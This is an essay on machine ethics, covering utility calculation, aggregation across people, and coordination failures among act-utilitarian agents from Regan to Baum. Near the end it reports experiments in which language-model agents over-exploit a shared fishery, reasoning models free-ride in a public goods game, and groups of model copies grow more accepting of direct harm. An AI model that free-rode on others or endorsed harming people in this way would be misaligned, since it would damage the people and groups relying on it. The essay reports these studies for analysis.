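# Individual utility calculation and collective decision-making in machine ethics

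## What does it mean for a machine to calculate utility, and where does a group come in?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral reasoning into machines. Its most ambitious aim is a machine that holds explicit moral principles, works out from them what to do in a given case, and can cite them afterwards as its reasons. The philosopher James Moor calls such a machine an explicit ethical agent. A cash dispenser that always pays out the right sum is at most an implicit one, because its designers made it behave honestly without writing any principle of honesty into its code. Value alignment, a neighboring field within machine learning, aims to train AI systems to behave as people want. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits the alignment problem into a technical part, how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them, and a normative part,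 which values to encode. The normative part also raises the question of who has the right to choose those values.

In much of the work in both fields, a machine lists the acts open to it, predicts the outcomes of each, scores those outcomes, weights the scores by their probability, and takes the act with the highest total. This procedure fits a single chooser with a single scale of value. A town choosing a flood defense has thousands of residents, each with their own scale, and many of them will think the town owes them something regardless of the total. Once AI systems advise or decide for whole towns, it matters whether the procedure also works for groups.

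### The basic terms

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone, or how strongly that person prefers it. The two can differ. For example, a smoker may badly want a cigarette that does them no good. Proposals for ethical machines have used both kinds of utility.

A person's preferences need some order before numbers can represent them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the two standard conditions. Preferences are complete if the person can compare any two outcomes, and transitive if someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If Ann likes tea more than coffee and coffee more than water, the utilities 3, 2, 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2, 1. Such numbers carry only ordinal information, which is the order of her preferences. Cardinal information also includes how strong the preferences are.

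John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 how to get cardinal information from choices between gambles. If Ann's utility is set at 10 for tea and 0 for water, we can find her utility for coffee by offering her either coffee for certain or a gamble between tea and water, and raising the chance of tea until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at 70 percent, coffee has a utility of 7, because 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The sum on the left is an expected utility, calculated by multiplying the utility of each of an act's possible outcomes by its probability and adding the results. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions chooses as if to maximize expected utility. The conditions are completeness, transitivity, a continuity condition that rules out infinitely large differences in value, and an independence condition,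 under which mixing the same third prospect into two gambles never changes which is better.

The theorem is about one person. The 10 and the 0 were arbitrary, and we can't tell from Ann's choices how her 10 compares with her neighbor's. Saying that Ann gains more from the last cup of tea than her neighbor loses is an interpersonal comparison, which requires some other source of information.

Act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, constantly requires such comparisons. A nurse with one free hour can visit either one patient who would gain 5 units of welfare or two patients who would gain 3 each. On this view, the nurse should visit the two patients, because their combined gain is 6.

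Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how many people's preferences can be combined into one decision. A procedure for combining them is called an aggregation rule. Adding up utilities and majority voting are both aggregation rules, and they can lead to different decisions. For example, three colleagues might prefer a Thai restaurant to an Italian one by 1 unit of utility each, while two others prefer the Italian by 4 units each. The Thai restaurant would win a majority vote, but adding up utilities would favor the Italian by 8 units to 3.

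### What the early proposals computed

*Towards the Ethical Robot* (Gips, 1991) contains one of the first sketches of a robot that reasons this way. A consequentialist robot, one that judges acts by their results, would need ways to describe the world, generate possible acts, predict what each act leads to, and evaluate the resulting situation. Gips located the ethics in the evaluation and wrote its general form as ∑ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the amount of good that comes to person i and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. An egoist assigns a weight of 1 to themselves and 0 to everyone else, an altruist assigns 0 to themselves and positive weights to others, a utilitarian weights everyone equally, and someone concerned with justice could give the worst-off more weight. The formula doesn't specify which weights to choose, or whether to include foreigners, fetuses, whales or robots at all, so people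 would have to settle many political disputes before the robot could calculate the sum. Gips also doubted that anyone could predict well-being in a form that can be added, or even compared, across people.

Fifteen years later, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, described Jeremy, a working program that implements Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, in which pleasure is the only good. The user enters the possible acts and names everyone each act affects. For each person, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three likelihoods. The program converts the pleasure levels to 2, 1, 0, –1 or –2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. For each act, it multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds the products, then displays the act with the highest total.

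Suppose a carer wonders whether to wake a patient for a visitor. Waking the patient is very likely to be very pleasurable for the visitor (0.8 × 2 = 1.6) and somewhat likely to be somewhat displeasurable for the patient (0.5 × –1 = –0.5), for a total of 1.1. Letting the patient sleep is very likely to be somewhat pleasurable for the patient (0.8 × 1 = 0.8) and somewhat displeasurable for the visitor (0.8 × –1 = –0.8), for a total of 0. Jeremy recommends waking the patient because that option has the higher total.

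Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as people do, given the same data, because it makes no arithmetic errors, is impartial, and can consider every option. That seems right, but the arithmetic is only a small part of the problem. The carer has to supply every estimate, including those for the sleeping patient, because Jeremy does not predict outcomes or measure pleasure. The menu also builds in a comparison between people by counting one person's "very pleasurable" exactly as much as another's.

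The Andersons and Armen gave up on the theory for a different reason. Most ethicists think it permits violating individual rights whenever that raises the total, such as by killing one person to save five. Their next program, MedEthEx, used several duties that can conflict, such as avoiding harm and respecting a patient's autonomy. It learned how to rank them from cases on which ethicists agree. For one type of medical dilemma with 18 possible cases, four training cases were enough. However, the method needs a consensus to learn from, and communities without one usually turn to politics.

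Preference utilitarianism still adds up utility, but it asks the machine to satisfy preferences rather than produce pleasure. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Caspar Oesterheld argues that moral rules that distinguish doing from allowing, or direct from indirect consequences, are hard to state precisely enough for a machine, and that the people affected care about what happens to them, not about the machine's intentions. Pleasure is no easier to define for an arbitrary kind of agent. Critics of a machine with fixed principles typically object that applying them strictly would lead to some horror that nobody wants, such as forced organ harvesting. Oesterheld answers that if nobody wants it, a machine that satisfies preferences will not do it. Such a machine will also let people govern themselves if they want to, unless other preferences are more important.

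This reply neatly answers objections about outcomes that everyone rejects. But most political disputes are about outcomes that some people want and others don't, and there the result depends entirely on the "unless" condition. Self-government becomes one more preference, which opposing preferences can outweigh.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, also tried to write the theory down in full. The paper models the world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by a fixed rule, so the agents are not specified in advance. For any physical structure in the grid, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a utility function u was the goal behind it. This probability is high if the structure is good at promoting u and u is simple. The structure's welfare is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by those probabilities,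 and the world's value is the sum of that welfare over every structure that ever exists. Oesterheld states that no computer could calculate this. Interpersonal comparison is also a problem, because u and 2u represent the same preferences equally well, yet 2u counts for twice as much in the sum. Oesterheld acknowledges this but chooses to "ignore the problem".

### The same recipe in trained models

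Few developers now enter utilities by hand. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Gabriel notes that this closely resembles act utilitarianism, which also maximizes a single quantity. The resemblance may favor theories that maximize something, since they are easier to express as a reward than theories of rights, which Gabriel describes as claims against collectives "that resist aggregation."

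In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment. Utility maximization appeared, openly or implicitly, in 87 percent of them, and 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values. The papers came from the literature that cites four well-known works on training with human feedback, so the sample was already skewed toward maximization. Smart and colleagues also report that most of the papers located values in individuals rather than in communities, but this finding is less reliable because their annotators agreed on the question only about 61 percent of the time.

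Whether trained models have utilities is a separate question. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, and found that a utility function fitted the choices better as the models grew. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a harder test, writing seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and comparing every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent chooser should never pick a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met that standard in 41 percent of the comparisons with reasoning off and 59 percent with it on, though a single small dip counts as a failure. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes that the models had rated highly as rewards for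 good writing, and concluded that coherent stated preferences are no evidence of motivation elsewhere.

The models' stated moral views also don't match utilitarianism. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that most models' answers strongly endorse equal concern for everyone and strongly reject harming one person to help others, a combination that fits no particular moral theory. So a trained model is not a utilitarian calculator by default, and someone has to build one deliberately.

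### Three senses of "individual"

The phrase "individual utility calculation" can mean that one agent does the calculating, that the calculation counts the welfare of individual people, or that it judges one case at a time. Criticism of one of these often does not apply to the others.

Jeremy is a single program with a single user. Real decisions may involve several machines, and their joint verdict can differ from the one each would reach alone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six language models a set of moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies that discussed each dilemma over six rounds. All six models rated direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, as more acceptable in groups. Their ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as with flipping a switch.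 Testing a model alone is therefore a poor guide to what a group of its copies will recommend.

*Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond, 1992) carefully defends the idea that all welfare belongs to individual people. Hammond assumes that a decision affecting only one person should depend on that person's welfare alone, and that for decisions affecting many, only each person's own prospects matter. For example, one plan might use a coin toss to decide whether to flood two villages or spare both, while another uses it to decide which one of them to flood. Every villager faces a 50 percent risk either way, so the second assumption makes the plans equally good. Someone who values a shared fate, or who fears losing both villages at once, will disagree. Hammond replies that the measure of individuals' welfare can include anything ethically relevant to them, and that nothing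 else should matter. That measure can include the villagers' dread of being singled out, but not a community's survival as something over and above its members' welfare.

Jeremy judges one case at a time, so it treats the sleeping patient as a single dilemma. If a thousand hospitals installed the program, the same calculation would in effect set a visiting policy, which would affect sleep, staff and trust in ways that no single entry on the screen records.

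### Three districts and a flood plan

A small example brings the difficulties together. A town has three districts, North, East and South, and must choose one of three flood plans. A machine has the following utilities for each district, treating the district as if it were one person:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| East | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| South | 3 | 0 | 4 |
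| **Total** | **13** | **14** | **9** |

If the numbers come from gambles, as Ann's did, North's 6 for plan B means that North is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of C. A machine that adds the columns picks B, but it needs a justification for adding them.

The margin is one point, which a change of scale in a single district could erase, and majority votes between pairs of plans would produce a cycle in which each plan loses to another. A is the worst plan for East, B for South, and C for North, so whichever plan the town chooses, it owes one district a reason for giving it the result it least wanted.

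The table also applies only if one machine decides for the whole town. Suppose instead that each of the three districts has its own machine to run its pumps. The best time for North to pump depends on whether East is already pumping into the same river, and vice versa. This is a coordination problem, meaning that the best act for each agent depends on what the others do, so the town can flood even if all three machines calculate without error.

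Even a single machine must aggregate the districts' utilities. The total of 14 is meaningful only if a point for North is worth as much as a point for East, and the districts' own choices between gambles cannot establish that. If the town uses only the three districts' rankings instead of comparing points, it needs another rule for combining them into one decision.

Even if the comparison is sound and B does produce the most welfare, South's residents could accept every figure in the table and still ask who put the machine in charge. More accurate utilities would not answer that question, because it is about legitimacy, the property of a decision procedure that gives it the right to bind people who disagree with the result. Gabriel raises the same worry about alignment in general, asking how to choose values for AI without a situation in which "some people simply impose their views on others."

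## If every agent picks the act with the best consequences, does the group do best?

The group does not always do best. Agents may have different goals, so the act one agent judges best may harm the others. Even agents with exactly the same goal can fail to achieve it, because they can't tell from the goal alone which plan the others are following.

### Agents with different goals

Suppose that North and East, two of the districts in the flood example, each have a machine that can either hold floodwater in its own tanks or dump it into a river that runs through both districts. The table lists North's utility first and East's second.

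| | East holds | East dumps |
|---|---|---|
| **North holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **North dumps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A machine that counts only North's utility will dump. If East holds, dumping gives North 5 instead of 3, and if East dumps, dumping gives North 1 instead of 0. East's machine faces the same payoffs, so both dump and each district gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

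Now suppose both machines maximize the total for the two districts. The total is 6 if both hold, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Holding raises the total whatever the other machine does, so both hold, which resolves the dilemma without any promise or punishment.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, proved that agents who all maximize the same total can never face a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the payoffs. Suppose each agent has an act that is best for the total whatever the others do, and suppose some other combination of acts would produce more than the combination of these acts. Now switch the agents in that other combination, one at a time, to their individually best acts. No switch can lower the total, so the final combination produces at least as much as the first, which contradicts the assumption.

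A similar argument answers the familiar charge that act utilitarians would ruin whatever they share. According to the charge, each person should cross a lawn because one crossing saves a little time and does no visible harm, but then everyone crosses and the lawn dies. Regan replied that the advice to cross holds only while few others are crossing. In Regan's example, Charlotte and Emily share a lawn worth 10. One crossing does 3 units of damage, two crossings destroy the lawn, and each crossing is worth 4 to the walker. The total is 10 if nobody crosses, 11 if one does, and 8 if both do, so if Emily crosses, Charlotte should stay off.

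A group of act utilitarians can still ruin a shared lawn. Once more people are crossing than it takes to kill the grass, one person staying off would not save it, so each walker is right to cross. Everyone can therefore be doing what act utilitarianism requires, even though the group would have done better if enough of them had stayed off.

### The same goal and a worse result

Regan's central case involves only two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. The numbers measure the value of the whole outcome, so the two agents have no conflict of interest. Neither can influence what the other does.

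| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

The buttons could stand for a choice between two pumping schedules. The new schedule works very well if both districts adopt it, and the old one works tolerably if both keep it, but everyone gets flooded if the districts choose differently.

Suppose neither pushes. If Whiff or Poof alone had pushed, the total would have fallen from 6 to 0, so each did the best act available given what the other did. Both therefore satisfy act utilitarianism, even though the total is 4 units lower than it could have been. They also satisfy it if both push, which gives a total of 10. Everyone always obeys the theory when the group gets the best result, but Regan calls it indeterminate in such cases because we can know that everyone has obeyed it without knowing which result they reached.

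Most people think the two should obviously push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended act utilitarianism in roughly this way, arguing that rational agents of good will who recognize each other as such will choose the acts that lead to the highest total. Regan agreed that pushing is sensible but denied that act utilitarianism makes it so. The theory compares Whiff's two acts with Poof's act held fixed, so it never compares the 10 in one corner of the table with the 6 in the other. People are making that second comparison when they call the answer obvious.

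Arguing from the agents' symmetry does not always lead to the best result. The argument is that, because the agents are in identical positions, perhaps the theory must require the same act of both, and both pushing is better than neither pushing. Regan's counterexample changes the numbers to 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. The symmetry argument then leads both to push, for 3, while the best result requires them to act differently. Something similar happens in the river example if dumping alone is worth 8 to a district instead of 5. The best total then has exactly one machine dumping, but the machines' common goal does not determine which one.

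Another proposal, which Regan attributes to Peter Singer, gives each agent an equal share of the credit for what the group achieves. Regan tested it on a project that needs 60 of 100 agents, each of whom could produce 1 unit by working alone. If the project is worth 110 and 99 agents have already joined, the last agent's share would be 1.1. Under the proposal that agent should join, which wastes the unit it could have produced alone, since the project needs no more help. If the project is worth 50 and 59 agents have joined, the sixtieth agent's share would be about 0.83, so that agent should stay away, and the group loses 50 to gain 1. Anyone designing rewards for a team of machines faces the same choice between sharing credit equally and rewarding each member for the difference it makes. Equal shares can reward waste and discourage a contribution the project needs, while rewards for making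 a difference leave the team open to the trap at 6.

### Why no theory about acts alone can fix this

Regan required a better theory to be adaptable. A theory is adaptable if the agents who satisfy it, whether one, some or all, always produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else does.

An agent who follows act utilitarianism alone does the best it can given what others do, but Whiff and Poof can both follow it and still miss the best joint result. The obvious alternative is to do your part in whatever pattern would be best if everyone joined in. If everyone follows that rule, the group does as well as it can. But a lone follower can do great damage. Whiff would push even if Poof were certain not to, and the result would be 0.

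Regan proved that no rule that concerns only which acts people perform can combine the two.

1. Suppose there is an adaptable theory of this type. For anything Poof might do, it must permit at least one of Whiff's two acts, and Whiff satisfies it simply by performing a permitted act.
2. Suppose Poof doesn't push. Whiff can then achieve 6 by not pushing or 0 by pushing. An adaptable theory has to get the best out of each individual follower, so it can permit only not pushing.
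3. The same holds for Poof when Whiff doesn't push.
4. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory. The result is 6, but two followers of an adaptable theory would have to reach 10. The supposed theory can't exist.

The proof assumes that performing the act is enough. Regan admits that gimmicks can evade this, such as a rule that anyone who doesn't push must also move their finger farther from the button than the other person does. Two people can't both do that, so they can't both satisfy the rule while getting 6, but nobody would call it a serious moral principle. A perfect method for working out what act utilitarianism requires doesn't help either, because if Poof doesn't push, the correct answer for Whiff is not to push, and vice versa.

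In Regan's case, both agents may already have calculated without error, but each lacks a procedure that takes account of how the other decides. Better prediction and faster search, which engineers hope will bring a calculating machine closer to the ideal, may therefore not solve the problem.

### Co-operative utilitarianism

Regan's own theory supplies such a procedure. Each agent should co-operate with whoever else is co-operating to produce the best result possible, given what the non-co-operators do. In outline, the agent goes through five steps:

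1. Be ready to take part in a joint effort.
2. Work out which other agents are willing and able to take part.
3. Work out what everyone else will do.
4. Find the best plan for the co-operators, given what the others will do.
5. Carry out your part of that plan.

If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff discovers this at the second step and is left as a group of one, whose best plan is not to push. That yields 6, whereas pushing alone would yield 0. If both are co-operators and recognize each other, the best plan for the pair is to push, and they get 10.

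The second step is difficult because agents can be wrong about each other. Suppose Poof is well-meaning but wrongly believes that Whiff is selfish. Poof won't push, and Whiff can only choose the best response to that. The same can happen if Poof believes that Whiff believes that Poof is selfish, and so on through endless levels of beliefs about beliefs. Regan does not require agents to have correct beliefs at every level, only a minimum of correct beliefs and no false ones at higher levels.

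The full theory turns the outline into a loop so that genuine co-operators find each other. An agent first treats everyone as a potential co-operator and forms a plan for that group. It then checks whether any member has made a mistake about motives, facts or the plan, removes those who have, and plans again for the smaller group. When no mistakes remain, the agent checks whether the others are ready to stop checking, and only then acts. Regan proved that a procedure of this form is adaptable and not viciously circular.

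Agents must know a good deal about one another's reasoning, not just predict one another's behavior. Regan conceded that nobody could run the full loop in daily life. He recommended a simplified version without the repeated checking, in which an agent dealing with a large population estimates how many people of each type will co-operate. This version no longer guarantees success, though Whiff and Poof would still reach 10 with it under ordinary conditions of trust. Regan also acknowledged that even the full version, which specifies what each agent should do given how the others decide, can't completely explain how they all come to stop checking at the same point.

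### Parfit's reply: predict, then choose

Derek Parfit, who had read Regan's manuscript for the publisher, came to think the project was unnecessary. His rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) distinguishes two meanings of "right." An act is objectively right if it would be the thing to do if the agent knew all the relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is the thing to do given what the agent has reason to believe.

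The subjectively right act, which has the best expected consequences, can differ from the objectively right act, which has the best actual consequences. Ten miners are trapped by rising water in one of two shafts, and each shaft is equally likely. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and closing the second gate does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third gate is subjectively right because it saves nine lives in expectation, compared with five for either of the others. It is certain not to be objectively right, because one of the other gates would save all ten.

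Regan's proof concerns objective rightness, while people deciding what to do can only aim at subjective rightness. For objective rightness, Parfit thought act utilitarians needed to add only that their principle applies to sets of acts as well as to single acts. If neither agent pushes, each has acted rightly, because neither could have done better alone, but the two together have acted wrongly, because they could have done better together.

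Parfit thought that in practice each agent should predict what the other will do and choose accordingly. The 10 stands out as the unique best result, so each can expect the other to aim for it. Parfit borrowed the idea of a "salient" option, one that each agent can expect the other to choose, from the economist Thomas Schelling. A salient option needn't be the best one. If two rescuers would save nine people by meeting at one place, ten by meeting at either of two others, and nobody by missing each other, the first place stands out because it is the only one where they would save nine. Guessing between the other two places would give them an even chance of saving nobody.

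Parfit noted that with Regan's numbers, the agents don't even need a good prediction. If Whiff thinks Poof is as likely to push as not, pushing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and not pushing has 0.5 × 6 = 3. Pushing has the higher expected utility whenever the chance that Poof pushes is above 37.5 percent, the point at which the two options are equal (0.375 × 10 = 0.625 × 6).

That figure also shows where the reply is vulnerable. Suppose each agent puts the chance at 30 percent. Pushing is then worth 3 and not pushing 4.2, so neither pushes. Each was too pessimistic about a willing partner, but neither will find that out, because each sees the behavior it predicted. Parfit considers a version in which a credible joker has misinformed both agents, and he blames the joker instead of the theory. That may be fair, but a machine that learned its predictions from years of the old pumping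 schedule could end up in the same position without anyone misleading it. *Act utilitarianism and dynamic deliberation* (1994) is less optimistic than Parfit, arguing that act utilitarians who know each other as such still seem unable to reach the best result in certain coordination problems, and that even a new method of computing expected utility designed for such cases falls short.

Parfit grants that other theories would sometimes do better, including rules that ignore what the joker said. He claims only that people who ignore their beliefs about others will lose more often than they gain. Acting on such beliefs seems a sound general policy for individuals, but this leaves open whether the group could change what its members have reason to expect.

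### Could calculating agents keep promises?

Parfit's advice works only if agents can form expectations about one another. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that perfect act utilitarians who knew this about one another would have trouble forming such expectations, and would therefore lose the benefits of truth-telling and promises.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* lays out the argument using a traveler who asks a perfect act utilitarian whether there is a late train. The speaker will tell the truth only if that has the best consequences, and it will only if the traveler expects the truth and acts on the answer. The traveler will expect the truth only if the speaker has a reason to tell it. But the speaker's only reason is the traveler's expectation, so the speaker has no independent reason to tell the truth and the traveler has none to expect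 it. A promise has the same problem, since the value of keeping it depends on someone relying on it.

One of Singer's several replies is that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. If I ask when the last bus leaves and there is an even chance that I will believe the reply, the truth is still more likely than any particular lie to get me to the bus stop on time. The handout's objection is that this advantage disappears with a yes-or-no question, such as the one about the train. Singer also argued that telling the truth helps maintain a useful practice, which gives the speaker the right kind of reason to tell it. But a single lie does so little damage to a practice that almost any benefit from lying would outweigh it.

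Singer suggested that agents could replace promises with honest predictions. "I promise to come" would mean roughly "I intend to come, and I will unless something better turns up, taking your disappointment into account." This is useful to know, but as the handout points out, it is less firm than an ordinary promise. A town that agreed to hold back its water on those terms would only be telling its neighbors what it expected to do.

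David Lewis answered Hodgson more directly in 1972. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he argues that Hodgson tacitly assumed that the agents could reason only from premises in the description of the example. Real agents also know about past behavior, and Lewis and Allan Gibbard both held that a precedent can give each party a reason to expect the others to do the same again.

Piper, in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, objects that this begs the question, because nothing could start a precedent in a society that publicly accepted no principle except utility. Gibbard and Lewis also give their agents just two options, whereas people without conventions would face a nearly unlimited number of possible acts. In the same book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper doubts that such a society could even have a common language, since language also depends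 on shared expectations about how people will use words.

Piper's objection is strong against building a society from nothing but the principle of utility. It is weaker against calculating agents that, like any real machine, would join a society with a working language and customs of truth-telling, because they would inherit those precedents. The remaining worry is that they might gradually weaken those customs by breaking them whenever a single breach seemed worthwhile.

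Regan took up a harder version of that worry, about punishment. In this version, a utilitarian ruler, Rex, punishes only to deter future crimes, and everyone knows there will be exactly n opportunities for crime. Punishing the last crime deters nothing, so Rex won't do it. Everyone knows this, so punishing the second-to-last crime can't deter the last one, and Rex won't do that either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier crime, so Rex never punishes anyone.

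Regan found that this chain of reasoning tacitly assumes that nothing Rex does can change what people expect. If a punishment today could make even some people expect one tomorrow, the argument would fail at that step. If expectations were fixed, punishing would be pointless cruelty, so a theory that forbade it would be correct. Deterrence by a known act utilitarian therefore remains possible. This doesn't show that one would establish it, because Regan adds that act utilitarianism is almost certainly indeterminate here too. Rex might be doing the best possible thing by punishing in a town that has learned to take threats seriously, or by not punishing in a town that hasn't.

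### Reasons that belong to the group

Several philosophers have concluded that individuals sometimes have a reason to act that comes from what their group could do. Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, defends this view with Regan's table of 10s and 6s. An individual weighing their own options compares outcomes only within a column or a row. To see why both should aim for the 10, they must compare the diagonal corners, each of which only the pair can bring about. Woodard compares this to dieting, where refusing one doughnut makes little difference but makes sense as part of a plan to refuse many. If an act can make sense as part of one person's longer plan, it is a small step to say that it can also make sense as part of a plan involving several people.

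In Regan's theory, an agent should play a part in the best group plan only with others who are willing to play theirs. Woodard disagrees, and thinks an agent can have a reason to play their part even when nobody else is willing. Woodard uses the example of George, a newly qualified chemist with a family to support, whose only job offer is in chemical weapons research. If George refuses, someone equally competent will take the job, so refusing makes George's family worse off and saves no one. Woodard thinks George still has a reason to refuse, because refusing is George's part in a general moratorium that chemists could bring about together.

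This looks reckless in cases like Whiff's, where acting alone yields 0 instead of 6. Woodard answers that Whiff still has a reason to play a part in the best plan, but that the reason to avoid the worst outcome can outweigh it when the stakes are high. This is a plausible account of why George's decision feels difficult for a person, but it leaves the most important quantity unspecified for a machine. Someone would have to decide how much an unrealized moratorium weighs against an actual salary.

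In *Doing Our “Best”?*, Hayward (2023) reaches a related position from within utilitarianism. Act utilitarianism treats other people's behavior as part of the world to which an agent reacts. But many of those people are also asking what they ought to do, so moral reasons help shape the behavior that each agent takes as given. Hayward argues that altruists who each follow individual reasons often do worse than altruists who reason as a team, and that utilitarians should accept both individual and team reasons as fundamental.

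*Consequentialism and Coordination Problems* (Portmore, 2013) describes two extreme approaches to deciding when to count on other people. One is to treat them like a hurricane, predicting what they will do and planning around it. The other is always to treat them as partners who will do their part.

Portmore uses the example of a single driver stuck behind a slow truck to show what is wrong with the hurricane approach. If the driver accelerates while changing lanes, they get to work on time (value 0). If they do only one of the two, they crash (–10), and if they do neither, they lose their job (–5). The enraged driver intends to accelerate straight into the truck. If we treat it as fixed that the driver's hands won't steer, then the foot shouldn't press the pedal, so the driver should do neither and lose the job. That is absurd, because the driver controls the hands as much as the foot and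 only has to form a better intention.

An agent usually lacks such control over another person, and relying on someone who won't co-operate can be disastrous. Portmore therefore takes a middle view, on which it is right to treat someone as a partner if the agent can ensure, by having the right attitudes, that they do their part. The basic duty is to have the attitudes one has decisive reason to have, and duties to act follow from it. Like Regan, Portmore applies morality to what goes on in the agent's mind rather than to which button the agent pushes. The driver's case also applies to a machine built from several modules. If a steering module and a speed module each treated the other's behaviour as a fixed circumstance, the machine could behave like the enraged driver, even though one designer controls both modules.

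### Multi-agent consequentialism

In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) tries to solve the problem while keeping the idea that an act is right if and only if no alternative would have better consequences. Baum begins with the German gas crisis of 2022, when a minister told citizens that every kilowatt-hour they saved would help, and critics replied that any one household's savings were negligible. If both sides are right, a country can have an urgent moral task to which none of its citizens has a reason to contribute.

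Baum's version of the challenge combines three claims, which together imply that the standard theory is inadequate by its own standard. First, people sometimes produce a worse result together than they could have, though none of them could have improved it by acting differently alone. Second, the standard theory implies that everyone in such a situation acted rightly. Third, an adequate moral theory should imply that if the group fell short, at least one person acted wrongly. Baum calls this third claim the principle of moral harmony, a name that comes from the philosopher Fred Feldman.

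Parfit's reply in effect rejects harmony for individuals and applies it to the group. Baum looks instead at how the theory assigns consequences to an act. What follows from Whiff's pushing depends on what Poof does, so the total outcome isn't yet settled when Whiff chooses. The judgement that Whiff acted rightly by not pushing is made in hindsight, with Poof's act already fixed, whereas moral harmony is a forward-looking claim about what would happen if everyone acted rightly. Baum argues that consequentialists have assigned consequences in the wrong way in such cases, and uses game theory to develop a general theory, multi-agent consequentialism, that also covers choices by several agents.

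Baum compares several ways of filling the gap, and the choice affects the result in Regan's example. Adding up the possible outcomes of each act gives 10 for pushing and 6 for not pushing, so both agents push. Looking only at the best possible outcome gives the same answer. Looking only at the worst gives 0 for each act, so it doesn't favor either. In the variant where the best total of 4 requires exactly one agent to push, adding up gives 7 for pushing and 4 for not pushing. Both agents therefore push, for a total of only 3, because a rule that treats identical agents identically can't reliably make them act differently.

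Baum argues in the thesis that an improved theory can guarantee the best collective result for a broad class of cases, but that no such theory can do so for another important class. Baum does not think that this refutes consequentialism. But someone who builds a group of machines can't assume that correct individual choices will produce the best collective result, and will sometimes need a signal, an agreement or an institution to break the tie.

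### What groups of language-model agents have done

Experiments with language models have tested some of these failures, although the agents were not act utilitarians. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which a small group of agents shares a resource and discusses how to use it. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and whatever remains doubles, up to the lake's limit. They can therefore take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons each. If they take much more, the stock shrinks until it collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

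All but the most powerful models of the time failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54 percent. Emptying the lake at once yields 100 tons in all, while restraint yields at least 600 over the year, or 120 for each agent. So even an agent that cared only about its own catch had good reason to want an agreement. Piatti and colleagues traced most of the failures to the models' inability to work out how their actions would affect the group in the long term. Communication also proved critical, which suggests that poor coordination contributed to the failures.

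One remedy was a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of considering what would happen if everyone did the same thing. The prompt described what would happen to the stock if everyone caught more than a certain amount, and the resource lasted significantly longer. The same test fails when Whiff applies it and Poof doesn't. In the lake, it gave the agents a forecast for the group and an obvious number to agree on, both of which they had lacked. Its success in a simulation does not show that an agent should rely on it among others who keep fishing.

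*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied a conflict of goals in a public goods game. Players choose how much of their own money to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. If four players share a pot that doubles, a contributed dollar returns 50 cents to the person who gave it and two dollars to the group. Whatever the others do, a selfish player gives nothing, while a player who maximizes the group's total gives everything. Agents could also choose to join an institution in which they could pay to reward or punish others. Some conventional language models sustained high levels of co-operation over repeated rounds. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, struggled significantly to co-operate and tended to free-ride.

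This kind of free riding comes from the goal an agent pursues, and more careful calculation can make it worse. With a different goal, the same calculation would recommend contributing. Among these failures, better models are most likely to avoid the lack of foresight seen in the lake. Both experiments used models that newer ones have long surpassed, so their failure rates are out of date. Regan's trap does not depend on how capable the model is, because Whiff and Poof fall into it without making a mistake.

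Discussion can help agents agree on a plan, but it can also change what they are willing to do. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, discussion made models more accepting of direct harm. These models had no resource to share and no conflicting payoffs, so neither free riding nor a failure to coordinate explains the shift. A designer who adds discussion to solve a coordination problem therefore has to recheck the group's moral judgements afterwards.

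## Should a machine's choice be judged as one act or as a policy for many?

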